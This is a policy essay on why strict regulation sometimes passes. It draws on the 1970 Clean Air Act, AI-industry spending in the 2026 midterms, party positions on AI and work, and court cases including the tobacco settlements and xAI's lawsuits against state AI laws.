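By the late 1960s many Americans were paying attention to pollution. Seven national conservation groups grew from 124,000 members in 1960 to 819,000 in 1969. With four newer groups, they had over 1.1 million by 1972. Schroeder supposed that four times as many people might vote on the issue as had joined a group, a bloc of 4 to 5 million. Richard Nixon won the 1968 presidential election by roughly half a million votes out of about 73 million. The multiplier is a guess, but a politician could have seen an opportunity even in a smaller bloc.

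Daniel Farber, another legal scholar, attributed the same laws to a "republican moment", a period when many citizens take part in politics and argue about the common good instead of their own interests. Schroeder did not claim to have ruled this out, but he thought successful movements usually combine principle with a personal grievance, such as fear for one's own health. Candidates can appeal to either motive when they seek votes.

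### How Nixon and Muskie raised the bidding

Pollution was barely an issue in the 1968 campaign. The federal air pollution laws of 1955, 1963 and 1967 had mostly paid for research and left regulation to the states, according to *The Making of the Clean Air Act* by Daniels, Follett and Davis. In early 1969 an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, drew national attention to the environment. The spill also helped Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine who chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution. His reputation as the Senate's "Mr. Clean" made him a strong contender to run against Nixon in 1972.

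Nixon tried to limit that advantage. On 1 January 1970 he signed a law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans. He then promised the country's "most comprehensive and costly program of pollution control" in his State of the Union address (Salon, 2016). In February he sent Congress a 37-point programme, and his administration proposed national air quality standards, which the 1967 law had lacked. Investigators working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the environmental bandwagon "the cheapest ride in town". They also attacked Muskie that year for accepting a weak law in 1967. The attack threatened the reputation his candidacy depended on.

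About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April. The House passed a clean air bill in June by 374 votes to 1. In September Muskie answered with a stricter bill that required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, five years before the administration's target date. The Senate passed it 73 to 0. Both vote counts come from the Natural Resources Council of Maine.

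Nixon considered vetoing the final version because of the car standards. His aides persuaded him to sign it and seek changes later, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020). He signed on 31 December and did not invite Muskie to the ceremony.

E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian called this a "politicians' dilemma" in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). Both politicians wanted credit for protecting the environment, and each risked losing it to the other if he promised less, so the law became stricter than either would have preferred.

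In their account, the environmental lobby's weakness helped produce a stricter law. As Schroeder summarises it, the groups were too new to have the standing to endorse a more moderate one. An established lobby could have told voters that a compromise was good enough, and both politicians could then have stopped trying to outdo each other. Without one, a moderate position left each man open to attack from the other.

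The White House records that Daniels and colleagues studied show that Nixon told his adviser John Whitaker not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because it couldn't be done. He wanted a position between Muskie's committee and its more conservative counterpart in the House. So Nixon was trying to avoid a damaging defeat on the issue rather than win the contest outright. The competition still affected the law, because Muskie had to go further than the president to keep his lead.

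The two parties also cooperated. Republicans on Muskie's subcommittee helped design the law in closed sessions, and National Geographic describes a young lawyer for the Republicans and his Democratic counterpart dictating notes for the bill as they rode home in a pickup truck. Daniels and colleagues think that distrust of government mattered too. Congress could not quickly end the Vietnam War or the unrest over civil rights, but it could deliver cleaner air, and voters could see the result. Rivalry better explains why Muskie needed a strict bill than why no senator voted against it.

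A private poll for the White House in May 1971 found that 79 percent of Americans considered air and water pollution very important. About 77 percent would close any factory that kept breaking pollution laws, and 45 percent would shut down polluters even when asked to assume that many of their neighbours would lose their jobs. The poll was taken five months after the signing, so it cannot show what Congress was responding to.

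### A game of outbidding

A simple game shows why two candidates might both promise more than they want to. The scores below are invented, and they measure how satisfied each candidate is with the result, not how good the law is for the public. Candidate A's score comes first.

| | B promises a weak rule | B promises a strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| A promises a weak rule | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A promises a strong rule | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

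If B promises a weak rule, A scores 4 by promising a strong one and 3 by promising a weak one. If B promises a strong rule, A scores 2 with a strong one and 1 with a weak one. A does better with the strong rule in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore promise strong rules and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had promised weak ones.

In these scores, each candidate starts with 3 points. A candidate who promises a strong rule loses 1 point through lost donations and angry employers. If only one candidate promises it, votes worth 2 points move to that candidate from the rival. A candidate gains from the strong promise, whatever the rival does, whenever those votes are worth more than the loss from donors and employers.

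When few voters care, the votes at stake might be worth only 0.5. A candidate who alone promised the strong rule would then score 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is less than 3. Both candidates would promise the weak rule without the industry having to do anything.

Donors can get the same result on an issue that voters do care about. If companies threaten to spend heavily against anyone who backs the strong rule, what a candidate loses by backing it might rise from 1 to 2.5. A candidate who backs it alone would again score 2.5 and would drop it. But the threat can backfire if the spending draws attention to the issue. If the votes at stake rose from 2 to 3, the lone supporter would score 3.5, and both candidates would go back to promising the strong rule.

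The parties also stop outbidding each other if voters trust only one of them on the issue. Suppose voters believe A's promises and ignore B's. If B promises a strong rule, it scores 0, because it would bear the drawbacks of the promise and still lose the votes. B scores 1 with a weak promise, so it keeps that one, and A can win the votes by offering only slightly more. Environmental voters in 1970 apparently had not settled on one party, since Nixon thought it worth competing for them.

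Promises to regulate also have to become law. Muskie controlled the subcommittee that wrote the Senate's bill and Nixon could veto it, so voters could have blamed either man for stopping it. Two candidates without such powers can keep promising stricter rules than each other without changing any law.

### Whether polluted states were protecting themselves

In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (2014), law professor Jason Scott Johnston offers an explanation that doesn't depend on two ambitious politicians. He argues that people in the older industrial states had become rich enough to want cleaner air, and that their states were already regulating polluters. A federal minimum therefore cost those states little, but it cost more in the less developed South and West, which had cleaner air and hoped to attract factories.

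Suppose Ohio's rules cost a factory $10 million a year and a cleaner state has no rules. The owner could save $10 million a year by moving there. If a federal minimum costs every factory $8 million a year, moving saves only $2 million. Companies and unions in Ohio then have a reason to support the federal law alongside environmentalists, including those in cleaner states who want to prevent development there.

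Johnston's theory explains some details that the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie does not. Federal law came to require pollution controls on new plants even where the air was already clean, which makes sense if one purpose was to stop factories from moving there. The theory also accounts for the failure of federal climate legislation. Most states rely heavily on coal or natural gas and would have lost from a price on carbon, while support came disproportionately from states with plenty of hydroelectric and nuclear power.

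The claim that states were already dealing with pollution is disputed. Andreen (2012), in *Of Fables and Federalism*, writes that the similar claim about water pollution lacks credible historical support. If industrial states had done little before 1970, a federal minimum would have cost their companies a great deal, giving them less reason to welcome it.

The votes on passage and the car standards both fit the rivalry account better. Members from states that expected to lose factories had reason to vote no, but only one member across both chambers did. The car standards applied to new cars wherever companies built or sold them, so they gave no region an advantage, and they hurt Michigan, one of the most industrial states.

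The water pollution law of 1972 fits Johnston's account better. Muskie's presidential campaign had collapsed by then and Nixon had stopped competing on the issue, but Congress passed a strict law over his veto. Johnston points out that it included large federal subsidies for cleaning up water, which gave members from many states a benefit to offer their voters.

Letters from lobbyists and votes on amendments would be better evidence than final votes, which can hide earlier fights. If Johnston is right, companies and unions in industrial states should have asked for uniform factory standards, and members of Congress from cleaner states should have tried to weaken them. If Elliott and his co-authors are right, the bills should have become stricter soon after each move by the rival politician, whatever local companies wanted. Both could be partly right, with rivalry explaining the timing and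 the car standards, and regional interests explaining the rules for new factories in clean areas.

Johnston's mechanism is probably weaker for AI. A factory can escape Ohio's rules by moving, but a developer that wants customers in California gains much less by leaving the state.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 congressional elections gave a partial test of whether an industry's money can stop politicians from competing to regulate it. Two networks of super PACs and related groups spent heavily on opposite sides, and both got most of their money from people in the technology industry. NDTV Profit published these totals shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

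| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Winners among candidates it backed | 41 of 48 (85 percent) | 10 of 17 (59 percent) |

Other political spending by technology billionaires was much larger. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and the crypto industry's Fairshake spent $166 million.

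Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing people who would win anyway. For example, a group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect about 43 winners out of 48, even if its money changes no votes. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI. It may have bought access to them, but it did not necessarily help them win.

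Close races are more informative. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, and crypto and AI super PACs had backed the loser in nine. Across the twelve races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But these figures combine the two industries, and crypto's super PAC was far larger than either AI network.

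The most striking loss was in South Carolina, the AI groups' largest bet of the general election according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Republican Senator Darline Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Reports of what Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

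Primaries are a better test of the AI networks because both largely stayed out of most general elections, as *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought its money would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Primary voters also choose among members of one party, so a national swing between the parties affects the result less.

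The biggest of these fights was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June despite this advantage. Industry money may have decided the race, but one primary is not enough to tell what would have happened without either group.

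The attack on Bores was also meant to deter other politicians. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, said Leading the Future wanted to keep lawmakers from taking political risks on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In the game, this is donor retaliation, which makes a strong promise riskier for every politician watching.

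It seems to have partly had the opposite effect. NDTV Profit reported that Bores's defeat mobilised AI safety advocates. OpenAI employees protested, and the company's president, Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to the network. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs were by then changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

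Two other candidates who had written state AI laws won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Scott Wiener won in San Francisco, which would have elected a Democrat anyway. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a closely divided district after making his record on AI central to his campaign. His victory is some evidence that a candidate can regulate AI and still win a competitive seat, but he ran in a very good year for Democrats.

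### The Democratic wave and the data centres

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several races in states that Republicans usually carry. A party that does this well will defeat many opposing candidates whatever their views on AI. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, backed several Republicans who lost. Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, in his primary, and he kept his seat. A candidate's party therefore seems to have mattered more in November than which AI network had backed them.

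AI could still have contributed to the wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, elected senator from Ohio, campaigned on voters' unease about the facilities, as did several successful House candidates. To separate this effect from the national swing, researchers would have to test whether Democrats gained more in districts with planned data centres than in similar districts without them.

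Local ballots are clearer evidence because people voted on data centres rather than on a party. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. These cities are probably not representative of American cities, though, since residents are more likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong.

In NBC's exit poll, two in three voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 percent of voters in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That wording combines two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills counts the same as one afraid of losing control of AI. A voter can also call several issues major factors in the same election. Neither result shows how many votes a candidate would have gained or lost by changing position on AI.

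Unlike the 1971 pollution poll, these questions also don't measure what voters would give up. Someone may think AI is harmful and still oppose a rule that delays a useful product or eliminates local jobs.

Anger over data centres also leads less directly to a safety law than anger over smog did in 1970. The Clean Air Act regulated the cars and factories that people blamed for the smog. A legislator can satisfy voters who dislike a data centre by changing zoning or electricity rates, without requiring anyone to test an AI model. Some politicians did connect the two issues. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

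Candidates the industry backed did not always support its positions either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Their votes on the new bills will be better evidence than their campaign statements.

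### When one party owns the issue

An election can associate an issue with one party, which hurts supporters who need votes from both. This happened to American environmental policy over decades. In the 1970s, federal environmental laws passed by average votes of 76 to 5 in the Senate and 331 to 30 in the House, according to Daniels and colleagues.

Politicians were still competing over environmental regulation at the end of the 1980s. George H. W. Bush campaigned in 1988 on a promise to be an environmental president. When he proposed amendments to the Clean Air Act, a critic published by the Cato Institute complained of a worldwide race among politicians to be the most "green". Congress passed the 1990 amendments by 89 to 10 in the Senate and 401 to 25 in the House, but it has made no comparable changes since. *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* contrasts the bipartisan support of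 1970 with later divisions so deep that Congress could not amend the law.

Manheim (2023), in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, argues that the 1970 act changed how Congress writes laws, and that this unintentionally harmed federal government and environmental management in ways that later helped divide the parties. Outbidding could plausibly have this effect, because candidates get credit for a promise immediately, while its costs come later and fall on particular industries and towns. Carmakers missed the act's original deadlines, and many states gave up ambitious plans to cut emissions after the 1973 oil embargo.

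But the lopsided votes of 1990 came twenty years after the law that supposedly caused the division. American parties have also moved apart on many issues unrelated to clean air, so environmental policy might have become partisan even under a milder law. In *The Creation of Enemies*, Orford (2021) looks for the roots of conservative polarisation on the environment in the period from 1945 to 1981. That period includes the near-unanimous votes, so conservatives outside Congress may not have shared the agreement within it.

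Parties in many countries already disagree about what AI means for workers. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026, for terms related to AI and automation in many languages. The search found 19,411 speeches. A language model picked out the 5,317 that dealt with work and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. The model was not given the speaker's party or the study's hypotheses. Its judgments of relevance matched a researcher's on 97.8 percent of 538 speeches. On a separate set of deliberately difficult speeches, agreement with a second researcher fell to 85.8 percent.

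Speeches that discussed AI and work together made up less than one percent of parliamentary speech even in 2026, so the issue is still new. Parties gave it similar attention but described it very differently. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat to workers, while 80 to 86 percent from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, and greens leaned towards threats.

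Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were investment and support for adopting AI, 21.8 percent were regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent were training, and 2.3 percent were compensation for workers who lose out. So in most countries, politicians have more often promised to speed up AI than to restrain it. Competition between parties can lead to weaker rules when each party wants credit for growth.

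Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties describe AI much as the mainstream right does. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. The United States may turn out differently, since populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley have proposed strict AI bills and attacked AI companies.

The study also found that governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, after accounting for party family, country and year. A party that demands regulation in opposition may therefore ask for less once it is responsible for the economy. The comparison cannot prove that taking office changes a party's position, because different parties were in government in different places.

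These results concern jobs, and a party may take a different position on catastrophic risk. They also come from speeches rather than votes, and the data end in the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Still, the results show that AI fits easily into existing disagreements between left and right about business and regulation, which makes it easier for the issue to become associated with one party.

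After the midterms, Democrats have the stronger claim to the issue. Dozens of them won after campaigning against the technology industry, and Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, wants the new majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. That message may win Democratic primaries, but it gives Republicans who support audits a reason to keep quiet. Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition.

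Nixon signed a law he disliked partly because he expected to face Muskie in 1972. Trump cannot run again, so he has less reason to match what Democrats offer on AI. Republicans who hope to succeed him in 2028 have a reason to match it if their voters care about AI and would believe them.

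## When courts push regulation forward and when they stop it

Supporters of a rule who cannot get it through a legislature sometimes go to court instead. Judges cannot write an AI safety law, but they can order an agency to carry out an existing law, decide that an old law covers a new danger, or make companies pay for the harm they cause. Such decisions are called court activism when they take regulation further than legislators or agencies would have on their own.

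Judges have to wait for someone to bring a case. That person needs a law to rely on, evidence of harm, and standing, which usually means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Opponents of regulation also sue, and they have already challenged AI laws in California and Colorado.

### Making an agency carry out its statute

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on pollution and to approve or reject each state's plan for meeting them. It did not specify what should happen where the air was already cleaner than the limits. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, was about to approve plans that would have let clean air get dirtier, up to the national limits.

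The Sierra Club and other environmental groups sued, and on 30 May 1972 a federal judge in Washington, John Pratt, ordered Ruckelshaus not to approve such plans. Pratt's short opinion in *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* relied heavily on the act's stated purpose, to "protect and enhance" the nation's air. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in 1973, which left his order in place. The EPA wrote rules to protect clean air in 1974, and Congress put a version of them into law in 1977.

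Johnston explained these controls as a way to stop factories from moving to cleaner states. They began with a lawsuit, so his theory explains why Congress kept them better than it explains where they came from.

Congress had allowed any person to sue the administrator for failing to perform a mandatory duty under the act, so the groups did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill. The main dispute was therefore over what the duty was.

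Few AI laws would support a suit like this one. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can choose not to act. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend a dangerous model but would not require it. Sponsors who want courts to make a reluctant administration act would have to write mandatory duties into the law and let outsiders sue to enforce them.

### Reading an old law to cover a new danger

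In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over climate change and that using such a power would be unwise even if it had one. Massachusetts and other states joined the organisations in challenging the refusal.

The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for Massachusetts and the other petitioners in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant covers any substance that people emit into the outdoor air, and the majority held that carbon dioxide fits, whether or not Congress was thinking about the climate in 1970.

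Standing was harder to establish. Massachusetts argued that rising seas were submerging coastline it owned, but American vehicles produced only about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, so regulating new ones could slow the loss very slightly at best. The majority thought a slight reduction in the risk was enough for standing, particularly when the plaintiff was a state. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the link between the EPA's refusal and any lost land was too speculative. A plaintiff who sued a regulator over the risk of an AI catastrophe would face the same objection and would have no existing damage comparable to the lost coastline to cite.

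The decision required the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger the public and to give reasons based on the statute, but it did not require the agency to regulate. George W. Bush's administration never issued a finding. Barack Obama's EPA issued one in December 2009 and set car standards the next year. Donald Trump's EPA repealed the finding in February 2026.

Extending old laws this way has also become harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a general consumer or trade law would probably fail that test.

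### How damages changed the tobacco industry

Smokers and their families had sued cigarette companies hundreds of times since the 1950s and won almost nothing. Juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued for the money the state had spent treating poor people with smoking-related diseases, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke.

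Other states filed similar suits. Florida's legislature helped by passing a law that let the state prove its losses with statistics instead of tracing each patient's illness to a brand of cigarettes. Leaked company documents also showed that an executive at Brown & Williamson had described nicotine as addictive in 1963, three decades before tobacco executives denied it to Congress.

In 1997 the tobacco companies offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation in return for protection from many lawsuits. That deal needed an act of Congress, and the bill died in the Senate in June 1998. Five months later the four largest companies settled directly with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and close their joint research and lobbying bodies. The other four states had already settled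 for about $40 billion.

The threat of losing was enough to make the tobacco companies settle before a final judgment, so no appeals court had to decide whether the states' main legal theory was sound. The companies also raised prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the settlement cost, although higher prices led some of them to quit.

Damages give a company a reason to be careful only if it could pay them. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. The precaution saves $30 million in expected damages, so a company that would have to pay in full will take it. A company with only $400 million to lose saves just $12 million and will skip it. Liability therefore works better for frequent, countable harms like lung disease than for a single disaster whose damages exceed what the company could pay.

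### The rules the Supreme Court rejected in 2000

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes without waiting for Congress. It declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes a device for delivering it. It then issued rules against selling and advertising cigarettes to minors, and tobacco companies sued.

Tobacco companies won by 5 to 4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The majority accepted that tobacco was a grave threat to health but ruled that no statute gave the FDA power to regulate it. The drug law would have required the FDA to ban a product it could not find safe, yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

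Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House. The law let the FDA restrict marketing, review new products and limit ingredients, and required it to reissue most of the 1996 rules, but barred it from banning cigarettes outright. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill, while smaller rivals complained that advertising limits would protect the company's lead. The court case had delayed the rules by about a decade, but it also led to a law that was much harder for opponents to challenge.

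### Whether courts can change much alone

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that American courts rarely produce significant social change by themselves. In his view, constitutional rights are often too narrow for what reformers want, and judges depend on the other branches of government and have no staff or money to carry out their orders.

His best-known evidence is school segregation. The Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1954, but ten years later only about 1 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. By 1972, after Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act and tied federal school funding to compliance, the figure was about 91 percent.

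Rosenberg thought courts could help only when judges had precedents to build on, there was substantial support in Congress and the executive, and the public was at least partly willing. Something also had to make people comply, such as a penalty, a payment, a market that could deliver the change, or officials who welcomed a court order as cover for what they already wanted to do.

The climate case fits his argument. The plaintiffs won in 2007, but rules followed only when a president who wanted them took office, and a later president who opposed them had the finding repealed. *Ruckelshaus* fits less well, because Nixon's administration fought the order and still had to obey it. But Pratt was applying a law that Congress had passed almost unanimously less than two years earlier, and Congress later endorsed his reading. Without that support, opponents could have overturned the order by amending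 the act.

Tobacco is the hardest case for Rosenberg. Congress had just refused to act, yet the states still won large payments and limits on marketing. But elected attorneys general had brought the suits, so the companies faced most of the country's state governments rather than a few private plaintiffs. A company can also pay damages without any official changing what they do, which avoids the problem Rosenberg found in the schools, where local officials could ignore a court order for years.

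Other scholars think Rosenberg used the wrong test. Michael McCann showed in *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of campaigns for equal pay, that even unsuccessful lawsuits helped activists recruit members and put pressure on employers. On that view, the failed federal tobacco deal still mattered because the lawsuits had led the companies to negotiate.

### Constitutional and legal limits on AI rules

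An AI developer can challenge a rule by arguing that the rule violates freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment can protect a social media company's choices about which posts to show. Developers say their choices about how a model answers deserve the same protection. The counterargument is that nobody at the company composes or foresees a particular answer, and that a rule against helping to build weapons targets danger rather than opinions. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output is speech.

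A company can also object to being made to speak. Judges are fairly lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, and stricter otherwise. Courts have drawn this line in different places. One federal appeals court struck down picture warnings on cigarette packs in 2012, and another upheld a new set in 2024. Also in 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

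That court now has an AI case. In December 2025 xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. A trial judge refused to block it, finding that xAI had not shown that the law put trade secrets at risk, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed.

The result may depend on how strictly the judges review the law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The trial judge applied an intermediate test, under which the state must have a valid interest in the information. California argues for a lenient test and says buyers need accurate information about the products. A broad ruling under strict scrutiny could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Even the intermediate test would give companies better grounds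 to sue. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law on its own free-speech grounds, arguing that the public needs to know how these systems work and that a few large companies control that information.

The Constitution also limits state laws. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a judge can strike down a neutral state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. AI companies argue that one state's rules in effect govern the whole country.

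The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pork Californians ate. The justices upheld the ban and refused to strike down a law just because it affects business elsewhere. A state law on frontier AI that treats local and outside developers alike looks reasonably safe under that ruling.

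Federal agencies lost an important advantage in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Since 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so in the text. This makes Callander's advice to delegate early harder to follow, because legislators who don't yet understand AI would have to specify quite precisely what the new agency may do.

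The ruling also constrains deregulation. For example, a judge would give no special weight to the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Deference to state agencies depends on each state's own law.

### Colorado's AI Act, from signature to repeal

The longest dispute over these arguments concerns Colorado's law, although no judge has ruled on them. The 2024 act required developers of AI systems for decisions such as hiring and lending, and the businesses that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company would be presumed to have done so if it followed listed steps, which for businesses using the systems included yearly assessments of a system's effects. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a House vote of 41 to 22 on 8 May 2024 and the governor's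 signature on 17 May.

The officials responsible for Colorado's AI law doubted it from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it with written reservations. Within a month he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor had announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats asked legislators to postpone it until January 2027, but a bill to delay and amend the law failed. That August Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, called it "really problematic" and complained that nobody had consulted him before it passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025).

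A special session that month agreed only on a shorter delay. It moved the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the law would force it to change the answers of its Grok model to suit the state's views on race. It also argued that:

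- the law reached AI systems anywhere in the country if they affected one Colorado resident
- important terms, such as "historical discrimination", were too vague to follow
- the law favoured some groups, because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past wrongs.

xAI did not have to wait for Weiser to penalise it. A company that a law directly regulates can usually show standing by showing that it has good reason to fear enforcement. The complaint also quoted Polis's and Weiser's criticisms of the law they now had to defend.

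The federal government joined two weeks later. On 9 January, Attorney General Pam Bondi had issued a memo setting up the AI Litigation Task Force that Trump's December 2025 executive order called for. The task force cannot cancel a state law itself, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out, so it must persuade a judge.

Bondi's memo had listed interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules as grounds for such challenges, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. In Colorado, the Justice Department (2026) instead relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, arguing that the law made companies treat people differently by race and sex to even out results. Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and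 its complaint did not discuss effects on other states.

The equal protection argument had a practical advantage because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join an equal protection case if its attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico admitted the government on 24 April, the day it asked.

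Colorado did not fight the suit. The same day, the parties jointly asked the court to pause it, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The order bars Weiser from opening investigations or taking enforcement action over violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed in that session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file that request. The order does not limit this protection to xAI.

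Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the original duties never took effect. The new law drops the duty of care, the yearly assessments and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can ask for an explanation, correction of wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. Vivek (2026) explains in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* that developers and users can share liability if a decision breaks the state's existing discrimination law.

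The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported that Weiser's department adopted its rules in late November. xAI's 28 days to file therefore end in the second half of December. If it files, companies may have to comply with the law for some time before the state can enforce it.

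The lawsuit mainly gave officials who disliked the act another reason to change it quickly, and federal pressure probably sped up the repeal. KUNC reported in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) that Polis's working group had already published its plan for a narrower law in March, and the session was due to end in mid-May whatever happened in court. A governor and attorney general who believed in the law could have defended it and made xAI prove its case.

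### What would carry over to frontier safety laws

Colorado's act concerned discrimination, so some of xAI's arguments would not apply to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Argument | Against Colorado's 2024 act | Against the three frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| The state dictates what a model says | Serious, because companies had to prevent discriminatory results | Weak, because the laws do not prescribe answers |
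| Forced disclosure | One claim among several | The main threat, because published plans are the core of these laws |
| Equal protection | The whole of the Justice Department's case | Hard to apply, because no duty depends on race or sex |
| Burden on interstate commerce | Any system that affected a Colorado resident | Similar reach, but weaker since the 2023 pork case |
| Vagueness | Several undefined terms | Weaker where the laws use numbers, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion |

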